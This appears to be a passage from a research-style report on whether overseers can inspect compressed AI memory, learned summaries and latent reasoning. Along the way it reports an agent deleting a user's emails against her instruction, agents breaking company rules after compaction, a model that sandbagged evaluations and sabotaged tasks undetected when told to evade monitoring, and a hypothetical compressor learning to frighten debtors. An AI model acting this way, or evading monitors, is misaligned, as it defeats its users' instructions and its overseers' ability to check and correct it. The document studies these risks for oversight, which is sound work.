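For activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the scores on questions about unfamiliar texts, out of 1, were:

| Method | Main idea | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Activation Oracle | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Best earlier method | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Translator trained only to write out the text | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| The same translator after preference training | 0.59 | 0.62 |
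| Smaller translator built from Qwen3-4B, after preference training | 0.63 | 0.62 |

The last row matters most for an overseer, because the translator was built from a different company's model and had half as many parameters as the model it read. The scores may be slightly too high, since the same judge provided both the training rewards and the final scores. More than a third of the smaller translator's outputs were highly repetitive.

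The amount of compute needed is another obstacle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed a day and a half on 16 H100 chips for the second training stage with a 27-billion-parameter model, and a verbaliser then has to write a paragraph for every activation. Torrielli and colleagues found that auditors can skip most positions. In three of four collections of transcripts, using descriptions of just 5% of positions, chosen by their place in the conversation, preserved about 96% of the success rate in finding a description of the threat.

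Even so, Anthropic commonly uses natural language autoencoders in audits. Bazzani and Mossing report that during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, the autoencoders revealed cases in which the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its own output mentioned. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that the company's interpretability team has turned towards work with a near-term effect on safety, partly because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects a model's activations directly.

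### Training a translator for a compressor

Anyone with access to a compressor can compress as many texts as they like and train a translator to recover each text from its vectors. An overseer can do this with the same reconstruction loss that engineers use to build compressors, but must freeze the compressor and train the translator, whereas engineers often freeze the decoder and train the compressor.

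A public-key cipher also lets anyone produce unlimited pairs, so the pairs alone do not explain why the compressor should be easier to read. It should be easier because a partly correct translator does better than a useless one. Cipher designers prevent this by ensuring that a key with a single wrong bit yields gibberish and gives no hint of which bit to change. A compressor, however, learned its code through many small adjustments, each making the vectors slightly more useful to a neural network. A translator that has learned only to tell contracts from recipes already has a lower loss than one that has learned nothing, and training can build on that. No theorem guarantees that the translator will learn to recover details such as a contract's termination date, but nobody designed the code to prevent it.

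The tests of verbalisers described above all used activations from ordinary language models, not memory tokens. There appears to be no published test of an Activation Oracle or a natural language autoencoder on memory tokens. The nearest evidence comes from the networks that Ye and colleagues and Deng and colleagues trained to write out compressed text. Success depended heavily on the compressor for Ye and colleagues and on the size of the network for Deng and colleagues, so a poor translation may be due more to the translator than to the vectors.

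Memory tokens have some advantages over the activations that verbalisers usually read. A compressor is trained to store a text's content in them, whereas an activation at the end of a sentence mainly has to help predict what comes next. A copy of the compressor's decoder would also be a natural starting point for a translator, and the first training stage may be easier because that decoder already works with memory tokens.

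On the other hand, 50 vectors may hold a thousand tokens, while Zhao and colleagues' texts had at most 64 tokens. Neighbouring activations also represent overlapping text, so an overseer can look for claims that recur across their translations. The overseer loses this check when a single vector holds a whole customer record, because there are no neighbours to compare.

An overseer who lacks the compressor would find Anthropic's method harder to use. The second stage needs only vectors, so a large archive of stored memory tokens might be enough. But the first stage needs text that matches the vectors, and without that text the descriptions may turn into a code that only the reconstructor can use.

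### What a translator could still miss

A translator learns to recover text, but the vectors may affect the decoder in ways that the text would not. Even a perfect translator would therefore not have revealed the missing refusals in Nguyen and Lin's experiment.

An effect common to all the vectors is particularly easy to miss. Suppose a compressor adds the same signal s to every memory token, and the signal makes the decoder more willing to approve refunds. Knowing s does not help a translator predict which text produced a vector, so the loss gives it no reason to mention the signal. A natural language autoencoder has the same weakness. Because s is part of every vector, it is also part of the average h̄ and cancels out:

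(h + s) − (h̄ + s) = h − h̄

The signal therefore contributes nothing to the variance that the descriptions have to explain, and the reconstructor can learn to add it back without help from the text. Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles, which failed to name the word that was present throughout their training, suggest that this can happen in practice. Even a signal that varies can go unreported if it is small. If it accounts for 1% of the variance, a description that ignores it could still reach an FVE of 0.99, far above what current verbalisers achieve.

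One possible remedy is to compare two sets of activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) subtracts the activations of an original model from those of a fine-tuned copy on the same input and has a verbaliser describe the difference. This recovered the secret word for most of the Taboo models tested. An overseer could similarly run the decoder on a known text and again on its compressed version, then have a verbaliser describe how the decoder's activations differ at the same later position. A signal that encourages refunds would then no longer cancel out. But compression also changes many other things, and the verbaliser might describe those instead.

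The overseer could also train an oracle on questions about the decoder's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request, and get the training answers by running the decoder. The training questions would cover only the kinds of behaviour that somebody thought to include.

Unusual content causes a different problem, because a translator trained on ordinary prose learns which words are likely and will tend to fill in something plausible when a vector is unclear. Zhao and colleagues found that their method invented patients' names far less often than earlier verbalisers did when reading activations from clinical summaries, a kind of text absent from its training. For customer records, the overseer need not rely on such generalisation. The compressor accepts any text, so the overseer can use it to make training data from a million invented records with random account numbers, which would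 train the translator not to guess them.

No amount of such data covers vectors that did not come from compressing a text. Someone may have edited a stored memory token, or adjusted it by further training, as Shopify did with its gist embeddings. A translator would probably still turn such a vector into fluent text. Compressing that text again would show that it doesn't match the stored vector, but not what the vector does.

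## Learned summaries written in words or discrete codes

A compressor can also write its output in words. In many AI agents, when the record of a long task nears the context limit, a language model replaces the older part with a written summary, a step developers call compaction. An overseer can read this summary without an adapter or a verbaliser. But training can change what a summariser writes, just as it changes a compressor's vectors, and text can also be incomplete or unintelligible.

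### Training a summariser on what an agent does next

Training can adjust a vector in small steps but not a word, because there is nothing halfway between "refund" and "invoice". Researchers therefore train summarisers by trial and error. The summariser writes K different summaries of the same history, a frozen agent continues from each one, and a program gives each summary sᵢ a reward R(sᵢ). The training signal for a summary is how far its reward exceeds the group's average:

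Aᵢ = R(sᵢ) − (1/K) Σⱼ R(sⱼ)

Summaries with a positive Aᵢ become more likely and the others less likely.

The most direct reward is whether the agent finishes its task. *Mem-W* (2026) uses this reward for an agent that operates computer screens, although its compressor produces vectors rather than words. The frozen agent attempts whole tasks, and the compressor earns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026) point out in *RECAP* that this reward reveals little about any one summary, because many later actions and summaries also affect the result.

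*CoMem* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a more immediate reward. It first records what a software agent does at each step when it has its full history. It then gives the same frozen agent a summary and its most recent messages, and rewards the summariser according to how similar the agent's next action is to the recorded one. Like the distillation loss, this rewards a summary for leading the agent to act as it did with its full history, including repeating its mistakes.

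The summariser has 4 billion parameters and typically turns about 28,000 tokens of history into 1,000. The table gives the share of 500 real software problems that three agents solved:

| Agent | Full history | Recent messages only | With untrained summariser | With trained summariser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 40.4% | – | 29.9% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Max | 57.2% | 46.6% | 42.2% | 51.0% |
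| GLM-4.7 | 69.0% | 59.4% | 58.3% | 62.7% |

For the two larger agents, an untrained model's summaries were worse than no summary. The trained model's summaries recovered 42% and 34% of what those agents lost when they had only their recent messages.

Other systems train the agent as well. In *CompactionRL* (2026), the agent writes its own summaries during practice tasks and learns from the outcome. Jiang and colleagues add a second reward to task success. It penalises each summary for the KL divergence between the agent's predictions given the summary and its predictions given the original history. The agent also learns to act from the summary as it would have from the full history. Compared with training on task success alone, this raised the scores of a 4-billion-parameter model by 4.6 points on web research and 4.3 points on software problems.

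An agent that learns to write and use its own summaries could in principle develop a private shorthand, as a jointly trained compressor and decoder can, and neither reward would penalise this.

### Whether other readers can use the summaries

Zhang and colleagues took a summariser trained for Qwen3-Coder-Max and used it with GLM-4.7. The agent solved 61.9% of the problems with this summariser and 62.7% with the one trained for GLM-4.7. The difference is four problems out of 500, which could easily be due to chance.

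Stronger evidence comes from another team, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SUMONE*, who rewarded a summariser for preserving the history itself. They hid about half of the old history, in blocks of roughly 512 tokens, and had a frozen model fill in the gaps from the summary and whatever remained visible. A third model judged how much of the hidden text came back (recall, rᵢ) and how much of the output was correct (precision, pᵢ). The reward for a summary S is

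R(S) = (1/n) Σᵢ (rᵢ + pᵢ) − λ |S| / L_max

where n is the number of hidden blocks, |S| is the summary's length, L_max is the longest length allowed, and λ sets the penalty for length. This is a reconstruction loss turned into a reward, and no agent takes part in the training.

The resulting summariser, SumOne, has 2 billion parameters and comes from Alibaba's Qwen family, as does the model that filled in the gaps. Zhang, Li and colleagues then gave its summaries to agents built on models from four other companies. The table shows the share of software problems that each agent solved:

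| Agent's model | Full history | Agent's own summaries | SumOne's summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78% | 66% | 74% |
| GLM-5.3 | 74% | 61% | 66% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 65% | 54% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 63% | 52% | 55% |

Each agent did better with SumOne's summaries than with its own, and none needed an adapter. Other companies' models benefited too, so training presumably didn't produce a code that only Qwen models could use. By contrast, OLMo needed a trained converter to use ARC-Encoder's vectors and still got most questions wrong.

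Being readable doesn't mean that a summary contains what a particular reader wants. Zhang, Li and colleagues also tested both summarisers on an agent's tasks and on general questions about long conversations, with scores out of 1:

| Summariser | Web research | Software problems | Questions about conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full history) | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Untrained, 2 billion parameters | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
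| CoMem | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| SumOne | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

CoMem's training helped agents act but left its summaries less useful for general questions than an untrained model's. This matters to overseers, who often want to know things the agent didn't need for its next step. The comparison comes from the SumOne paper, and CoMem's training on software tasks may explain part of the gap. But SumOne's score of 0.47 is also far below the 0.77 for the full text.

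Neither team tested whether people could answer questions from the summaries. Zhang, Dong and colleagues read some of them, though, and report that one still contained the cause of a software bug more than 50 steps after the agent had found it. Their training also includes a small penalty for drifting from the original model's way of writing, which should help keep the summaries in ordinary English.

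### Symbols that people can't read

A compressor that doesn't start from ordinary language can produce symbols that mean nothing to a person. *Large Language Model as Token Compressor and Decompressor* adds about 8,000 new symbols, called Z-tokens, to the vocabulary of a small Qwen3 model. A compressor built from that model turns a text into a sequence of Z-tokens and sets the length of the sequence, so that dense passages get more symbols than repetitive ones. A decompressor turns the sequence back into text or answers questions from it.

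An overseer would struggle to compile a dictionary of the 8,000 symbols because a symbol's meaning depends on its context and the compressor can encode one sentence in several ways. Two differently worded sentences about a government's response to a financial crisis shared symbols 42 and 87, which suggests that these symbols stand for something like government intervention in the economy. That meaning is too vague for a dictionary entry and would not help recover a date or an amount.

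The researchers checked whether the symbols were arbitrary by comparing the passages in which each one occurred. A separate language model rated the passages' similarity, which averaged 0.75 on a scale where identical passages score 1. This figure is hard to interpret without a comparison to randomly chosen passages, which such models often rate as fairly similar too.

The paper reports almost perfect reconstruction of Wikipedia text at a compression ratio of about 5, with a BLEU score of 99.3 out of 100. This is hard to accept given how little information a Z-token can hold. Each Z-token is one of 8,000 symbols, so it carries at most 13 bits. The smallest Qwen3 model had a perplexity of about 30 on this text, so specifying each word token takes about log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits, even when the model has the correct preceding words. Five word tokens therefore need about 25 bits, nearly twice what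 one Z-token can hold. In a separate test, where the decompressor had to continue from its own output, BLEU was only 58 for 100-token texts and 38 for 500-token texts. Those scores are easier to reconcile with this calculation.

The low capacity helps oversight because it leaves far less room for anything that was not in the contract. About 200 Z-tokens could replace the 1,000-token contract, and together they hold at most 2,600 bits, compared with more than 4 million in 50 vectors. Another model can also learn to use Z-tokens. The researchers trained a separate model to work entirely in them, and the system scored 39.0 with it and 39.3 without it on a test of questions about long texts.

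Ordinary words can be just as opaque to people. *RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used reinforcement learning to search for short prompts that make a language model perform a task such as classifying reviews. The prompts it found were often ungrammatical gibberish, yet many also worked on other models, especially when moved from a smaller model to a larger one. Similarly, Hewitt and colleagues' odd synonym "lack" worked on a second model, shortening its answers.

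An overseer who can't make sense of a text may still be able to use a trusted model to find out what it does. The evidence comes from short prompts that encode a task, and it may not extend to long, detailed documents. Another model's response to a strange text also doesn't explain why the text works.

### OpenAI's compaction item

OpenAI's encrypted record of earlier context probably contains ordinary words, although its customers can't read them. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), a post by an OpenAI engineer, explains that the company's coding agent, Codex, at first sent the conversation to a model with instructions to summarise it and used the readable summary from then on. Codex now calls a dedicated service, which returns a compaction item with encrypted content.

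Bolin writes that this content preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation, which might suggest that it consists of vectors. But in its developer guide, OpenAI also calls the item "the summary" and explains that automatic compaction stores in it the definitions of tools added during the conversation, in their original order. According to gu-log's *Reverse-Engineering Codex*, the developer Kangwook Lee reported in 2026 that the content appears to be an ordinary model-written summary, but did not rule out that the item also holds other information.

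If this is right, the item is unreadable only because it is encrypted, and OpenAI can decrypt it, as its servers must whenever a conversation continues. Bolin notes that when customers don't allow OpenAI to retain their data, the company keeps the decryption key for the model's encrypted reasoning but not the data. If compaction items work the same way, an investigator would need the item from the customer and the key from OpenAI.

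Customers can keep their own copies of the messages they sent and received, but they can't check which parts of the conversation the model still has. If a customer told the agent at the start never to contact a supplier directly, the customer can't see whether that instruction is in the summary.

OpenAI has since extended encryption to other parts of Codex. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reports that since early June 2026, the session history has shown an unreadable string in place of the task that a main agent gives a subagent. These instructions were previously in plain text, so here too the obstacle for developers is access rather than the form of the message.

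### Rules that disappear from summaries

It can matter a great deal whether a summary preserves an instruction. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to suggest deletions but do nothing until she approved. The agent began deleting messages anyway. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her explanation that her inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost her instruction. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* adds that she repeatedly told the agent to stop. Her explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. She had also tried to remove every instruction telling the agent to be proactive, and said she might have missed one.

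A controlled experiment supports her explanation. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, followed by a long stretch of ordinary work and then a request that would break the rule. Across seven models, no agent broke the rule while it was still in the context. After compaction, they broke it 30% of the time on average. The rate was 59% for two of the models and zero for another.

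Chen traced the failures to the summaries. In a sample of 81 compacted sessions, the rule survived in 18, and no agent broke it in those sessions. In the other 63, the agents broke it 40% of the time. With one model, GLM-5.1, removing the rule from a summary by hand produced violations in 60% of cases, and restoring it eliminated them. The model also obeyed the rule in a long, uncompressed context, so length alone did not cause the violations.

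It mattered more which model wrote the summary than which model acted on it:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek agent | GLM agent | Claude agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

The figures are the share of cases in which the agent broke a company rule. Each is based on only 15 cases, but the differences between the rows are large. An agent that seems reliable with its own summaries may therefore become unreliable when engineers switch to a cheaper summariser.

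The rules lost from the summaries were mostly specific to one organisation. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules such as a spending limit or a ban on outside email, and by 6 points for general safety norms such as not disclosing personal data. The models follow general norms even if nobody states them, but they can learn a company's spending limit only from the context. Rules in the system message, which compaction does not change, were never lost.

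Chen deliberately used very short summaries. When the limit rose from 15 words to 300, the share of summaries that kept the rule rose from 23% to 88%. Milder compression of an agent's standing instructions seems to do little harm on average. Hou (2026), in *Control Under Compression*, tested it in 15,525 runs and found that agents completed 92.7% of tasks with instructions rewritten to three quarters of their length, compared with 93.8% with the full instructions. But results varied a lot between sets of instructions, so Hou recommends testing each set separately.

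These lost rules resemble the lost refusals in Nguyen and Lin's study of compressed requests, but they are much easier to diagnose. An overseer with a written summary can search it for the rule and put the rule back. Chen automated this by storing the rules separately and adding them again after every compaction, which used about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero. With vectors, the overseer would need a reliable way to detect the rule, and with an encrypted summary, only the company with the key could check.

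### Summaries that have to keep commitments

Rules can be stored separately only once they have been identified. Trukhina and Vashkelis (2026), in *Compress the Context, Keep the Commitments*, propose extracting from a conversation every statement that could make a later answer right or wrong. In one example, a user planning a trip to Lisbon asks for bookstores and viewpoints, and rules out a rental car and heavy nightlife. A typical prose summary mentions the bookstores but leaves out that the user doesn't want a rental car. Their system, Context Codec, would store "no rental car" as a separate record with its type, its scope, how much harm its loss would do, and a reference to the message it came from.

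This makes it possible to measure what a summary loses. If A is the set of commitments that matter for a task and Z is the set that someone can recover from the summary, the basic measure is the share that survives:

recall = |A ∩ Z| / |A|

Weighted recall counts important commitments more heavily. Suppose a contract contains ten commitments and a summary keeps all of them except the penalty clause. Unweighted recall is 0.9. If the penalty clause has a weight of 5 and the others have a weight of 1, weighted recall is 9/14, or about 0.64.

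The measures also distinguish a missing commitment from a changed one. Trukhina and Vashkelis list several kinds of change, including a "must" that becomes a "should", a prohibition that becomes a permission, and a commitment the summariser made up. These fluent errors are the hardest to notice in a reconstruction.

Extraction is the weak point because any commitment the extracting model misses is left out of the records. Measuring recall requires a complete list of commitments, which usually only a person can provide. Context Codec tries to limit the damage by keeping the original wording of anything related to safety, and the entire original message when the extraction of an important commitment is uncertain. *Rethinking Agent Trajectory Compression* (2026) describes a similar safeguard for agents, in which the system passes on exact values unchanged, keeps the full text if it can't show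 that a shorter version is adequate, and stores the original record outside the agent's context.

These measures also work when the compressed version isn't text. An engineer could list a contract's commitments, compress the contract into 50 vectors, query the decoder about each commitment, and compute recall the same way. The result would show what that decoder can recover, but an overseer would have to rely on the decoder's answers, whereas anyone can check a written summary against the list.

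## The argument that compressors create a blind spot for oversight

An overseer who can check a stored contract only by asking the decoder about it depends on the system they are supposed to be checking. This suggests a more general argument, that compressors create a blind spot: information shapes what an AI system does, and the people responsible for the system can't see it. The argument has four premises:

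1. The vectors carry content that affects what the decoder does.
2. Overseers cannot recover that content from the vectors at an acceptable cost.
3. They cannot get it anywhere else.
4. It is content that oversight needs.

All four have to be true of the same content. A contract's termination date may affect the decoder's answers and be hard to read from the vectors, but there is no blind spot if someone still has the contract. So the argument can hold for one deployment and fail for another that uses the same compressor.

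### Objections to the premises

The vectors' effect on behaviour is hard to deny, because a compressor whose vectors changed nothing would be useless. The effect is sometimes small, as in Rahman and colleagues' tests, where the vectors added little to a window of plain text. But a small average effect can hide a large effect on a few requests. Some effects, such as the loss of refusals in Nguyen and Lin's experiments, also have little to do with the content that engineers meant to store.

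How hard it is to recover the content depends on what the overseer has and what they want to know. Someone who can run the compressor can train a translator for its vectors, and a company that can afford to train a compressor could probably afford to train a translator too. Reliability is the bigger obstacle, since verbalisers often get names and numbers wrong and apparently haven't been tested on memory tokens. For now, the premise is reasonable for exact details but doubtful for the general subject of a document.

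Sceptics can also object that none of this is new. Every language model turns its input into activations that people can't read, and the attention cache for an uncompressed contract contains far more unreadable numbers than 50 memory tokens do.

Ordinary activations differ in that they come from text. Anyone with the model and the text can recompute them, and long reasoning has to return to text along the way. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, makes this second point. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, information moves from lower layers to higher ones and can get back to the lower layers only through the tokens the model writes. A chain of reasoning with more steps than the layers can carry out must therefore pass through written tokens, which act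 as the model's working memory. Because models learn to write from human text, people can by default understand these tokens.

Korbak and colleagues don't regard this as a guarantee, because a model might write harmless-looking reasoning and do the incriminating part in its activations, and some dangerous actions may need little reasoning. They also warn that models that reason in vectors might not need to write down any of their thoughts.

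Memory tokens that enter the decoder in place of word embeddings give information another path back to the lower layers. This hardly matters if the compressor reads only text, because an overseer could read the same text. But if the compressor also reads its own earlier vectors, information can circulate without ever becoming words. The sceptics' objection therefore holds for a compressor that reads a document once, but not for one that keeps updating its own output.

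Many overseers could also read the source text, because it is on file. A company that compresses contracts, for example, normally keeps the originals. But the source text doesn't show what the vectors retained. If compression swapped the buyer and the seller, the decoder would work from that error, and reading the contract wouldn't reveal it.

Companies also delete text, sometimes because privacy rules require it. A company that deletes a customer's messages but keeps the vectors hasn't really deleted the messages if someone can recover them from the vectors. If nobody can, the company is running an assistant on a record it cannot inspect.

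One objection to the last premise is that overseers can check what the system does, whatever form its memory takes. They can read its emails, test its code and compare its answers with the contract. This may well be enough for a system that answers questions about documents. But when an agent works alone for days, overseers often find a problem in its outputs only after the damage is done, and they may not find the cause. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that monitoring written reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

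In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said that reading the agents' reasoning was one of the only ways for investigators to establish what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*). In a longer incident, the agents' stored notes could be just as important, since they would contain the instructions and plans that connect one day's actions to the next.

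### Monitoring reasoning that never becomes text

Experiments can partly answer how much an overseer loses when readable text disappears. The closest experiment is about reasoning, not memory. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, August 2026) compared models that write out their reasoning with models that reason in vectors, a method called latent reasoning. A latent model feeds six vectors back into itself, one after another, and then writes the answer.

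All the models came from the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model. One latent method, CODI, trains the model to imitate a version of itself that writes out its steps. The other, SIM-CoT, also trains a decoder to turn each vector back into the written step it replaces.

The monitors had to detect whether a model had relied on a hint. The hint was a sentence, added to each question, in which the user suggested the correct answer. The researchers counted a model as relying on the hint if it gave that answer with the hint and a different answer without it. Some models did not follow hints at first, so the researchers trained all of them further until they did. After this training, CODI solved 54% of the math problems without a hint and 95% with one.

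Each monitor received only the version with the hint. Some monitors were language models trained to classify text, which could include the reasoning or a rough translation of the latent vectors into words. Others were probes, small classifiers that take the model's activations at the answer. The table gives each monitor's AUROC, the probability that it scores a case of hint reliance higher than a case without it. Guessing would give 0.5. The columns headed "new" are for datasets the monitors had not been trained on. The scores for familiar data are calculated from these and the changes the paper reports.

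| Model | What the monitor uses | Maths | New maths | Everyday questions | New everyday questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Reasoning and answer | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written reasoning | Activations | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI | Answer only | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI | Answer and translated vectors | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| CODI | Activations | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
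| SIM-CoT | Activations | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

On familiar maths problems, a probe detected hint reliance about as well in the latent models as in the model that wrote out its steps. Written reasoning helped reveal this reliance because it often contradicted the answer. The last calculation disagreed with the answer 79% of the time when the model had relied on the hint, compared with 4% otherwise. On everyday questions, the model could write a plausible justification for almost any answer, and its reasoning disagreed with its answer only 26% of the time when it had relied on the hint, compared with 7% otherwise.

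The translated vectors were useful for maths, where they often contained numbers from the calculation, but nearly worthless for everyday questions. There, SIM-CoT's decoder, trained specifically to turn the vectors into words, produced much the same phrase about "people" for every one.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and how much access the monitor has to the model's internals matter most, and that whether the reasoning is latent matters less. The results on familiar data support this, but on new everyday questions the probe's score fell by 0.05 for the model with written reasoning, 0.17 for CODI and 0.25 for SIM-CoT (last column of the table). On those questions, the SIM-CoT probe did little better than guessing, so an overseer who had tested it only on familiar ones would have greatly overestimated its reliability.

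The experiment also covers only one small model and one kind of behaviour that the researchers trained into it. Earlier work found that removing the latent vectors does not reduce accuracy on everyday questions, so the vectors may have contained little for a monitor to find.

The method would work for memory too. An overseer could add an item to a document, compress both versions, check whether the item changes what the decoder does, and use the results to train a probe. The findings apply less well to memory, because Ferreira and colleagues' monitors were for detecting one known behaviour, while an overseer of a memory often doesn't know what to look for. Every text monitor also had access to the question and the hint, which would be the missing parts in a compressed memory.

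The best probes also used the model's activations while it produced the answer, so someone with only an archive of stored vectors could not use these probes without running the decoder. Probes restricted to the reasoning itself generally scored lower on everyday questions. Access to internals therefore has to include the running system, which in practice favours the company that operates it over an outside investigator. Even the company has to use such a monitor carefully, because training a model against a monitor can make the monitor less effective.

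### Three cases

Suppose a company compresses its assistant's fixed prompt once and keeps the original, as Shopify did with its 6,000-token prompt. The resulting vectors affect every conversation, and people can't read them. But an overseer can ask for the original prompt, so the argument's premise that the content is unavailable elsewhere is false in this case.

The remaining risk is that the vectors have dropped or weakened a rule. Because there is only one set of vectors, engineers can test it thoroughly before release and spread the effort over millions of conversations. This no longer holds if the company trains the vectors further without updating the written prompt, as Shopify's account suggests it might.

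**A memory that the agent keeps rewriting.** Now suppose an agent negotiates with suppliers for six weeks. Every night, a compressor E combines the previous memory with the day's messages xₜ into a new set of vectors, and the company then deletes the messages:

mₜ = E(mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

By the end, the agent is acting on promises, prices and instructions that are no longer written down in the company's records. Overseers need this information. The suppliers may have copies of their own messages, but nobody has a copy of the agent's internal instructions. If the compressor has 32 layers, information from the first day has passed through 1,344 layers, possibly without ever becoming text. A compressor would need special training to use those layers for extended reasoning, but the architecture no longer rules it out.

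The doubtful premise in this case is that overseers cannot recover the content from the vectors. With access to the compressor, they could invent thousands of six-week negotiations, compress them in the same way, and train a translator to turn the resulting vectors back into text. Each example would need 42 rounds of compression, which would take a lot of computation but is possible. Checking the translation would be harder than for a single contract, because the compressor built up the vectors over 42 nights and compressing a recovered text in one go would not reproduce them.

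Repeated rewriting could also change the content. If a detail had a 99% chance of surviving each rewrite, it would survive all 42 only 66% of the time. So even if the company had kept every message, it wouldn't know which ones still influenced the agent.

None of the twelve compressors compared earlier keeps a memory in this way. AutoCompressors come closest because each new set of summary vectors depends on the earlier sets, but those sets also remain available. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes such a memory. A fictional AI company gives its agents a long-term memory made of vectors instead of written notes. The vectors hold more information and express finer distinctions in meaning, but people can't read them, so researchers have to ask the model to translate or rely on imperfect interpretability tools.

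A scenario isn't evidence that companies will do this, though LatentPress shows why they might want to. Its decoder answered questions about past conversations far better from vectors than from shorter written summaries. But OpenAI's compaction item probably contains an encrypted written summary, so at least one leading company's coding agent seems to work adequately with text.

**A compressor trained on rewards.** A compressor may also add something that was never in the text. *Mem-W* trains its compressor on whether a frozen agent completes its task, and that reward doesn't require the vectors to agree with the source. Suppose a company trains a compressor this way for a debt-collection agent, with a reward for each customer who pays. The vectors for a customer's file might encode a conclusion that isn't in the file, such as that this customer pays when frightened. The vectors might also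 make the agent more aggressive towards everyone.

Keeping the file doesn't help here, because the conclusion isn't in it. Training a translator to recover the file wouldn't teach it to report the conclusion either. Overseers would want to know the conclusion, since it could explain why the agent treats people badly.

The argument is weakest on whether compressors actually learn anything of this kind. After Guo and colleagues rewarded correct answers, their model answered more questions correctly from its vectors than from the full documents, but it may simply have learned to use the documents better. Khashabi and colleagues showed that misleading vectors are possible, but they designed their prompts to mislead. Nobody seems to have tested whether a compressor trained on task rewards learns harmful steering by accident. Of the three cases, an experiment would be most informative here, because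 a researcher could choose a reward that encourages bad behaviour and then look for it.

### The dispute over Astra

Much of the public argument about unreadable AI concerns reasoning. In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. A model with recurrent depth runs some of its layers several times before it writes the next token. It can therefore do more work between tokens, which makes it cheaper to run but leaves less of its reasoning in words.

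*What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) uses "neuralese" to mean reasoning in a form that people can't reliably understand. In the article, Ryan Greenblatt calls the news, if true, possibly the worst development for AI safety so far. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that the company seemed to be crossing "one of the few redlines" in the industry. But several experts in Kahn's article worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. They feared that if OpenAI gained an advantage from a little recurrent depth, competitors would use more of it.

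Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the 2025 position paper, replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring written reasoning. As evidence, Pachocki wrote that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model that could do little in a single step. If so, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning on hard problems. Pachocki also expected monitoring to become harder even if architectures didn't change. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes Pachocki as wanting to avoid "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting".

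According to Semafor, Greenblatt observed that GPT-6 Astra seemed able to solve hard competition math problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on evaluations, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the written reasoning, and found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

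This decline doesn't show whether recurrent depth was responsible. Pachocki and fourteen co-authors (2026) later gave both sides some support in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They found that models reason better without writing when they become better at predicting text, and after some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over its written reasoning. They use the ability to reason without writing and the ability to control written reasoning as imperfect indicators of how hard a model is to monitor, and expect monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent. Architecture is therefore one cause among several, which is slightly less comfortable for OpenAI than Pachocki's first reply. Mowshowitz (2026) reached a similar view in *An Alien Mind* in September,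 calling the situation alarming but less so than it had briefly appeared.

The dispute is relevant to compressed memory mainly as a comparison. Recurrent depth lengthens the computation between two written tokens, apparently by a limited factor in Astra's case. A vector memory that is repeatedly rewritten has no such limit, and it can preserve information for weeks. If critics are right to treat Astra as a dangerous precedent, they have at least as much reason to object to the six-week negotiator, but much less reason to object to a compressor that shortens a contract and leaves the decoder to write out its reasoning as before.

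### What developers have to report

Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure how well overseers can monitor a model's reasoning, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If a company chooses an architecture whose reasoning people can't monitor, it should explain why. OpenAI followed part of this advice by reporting Astra's decline in its system card.

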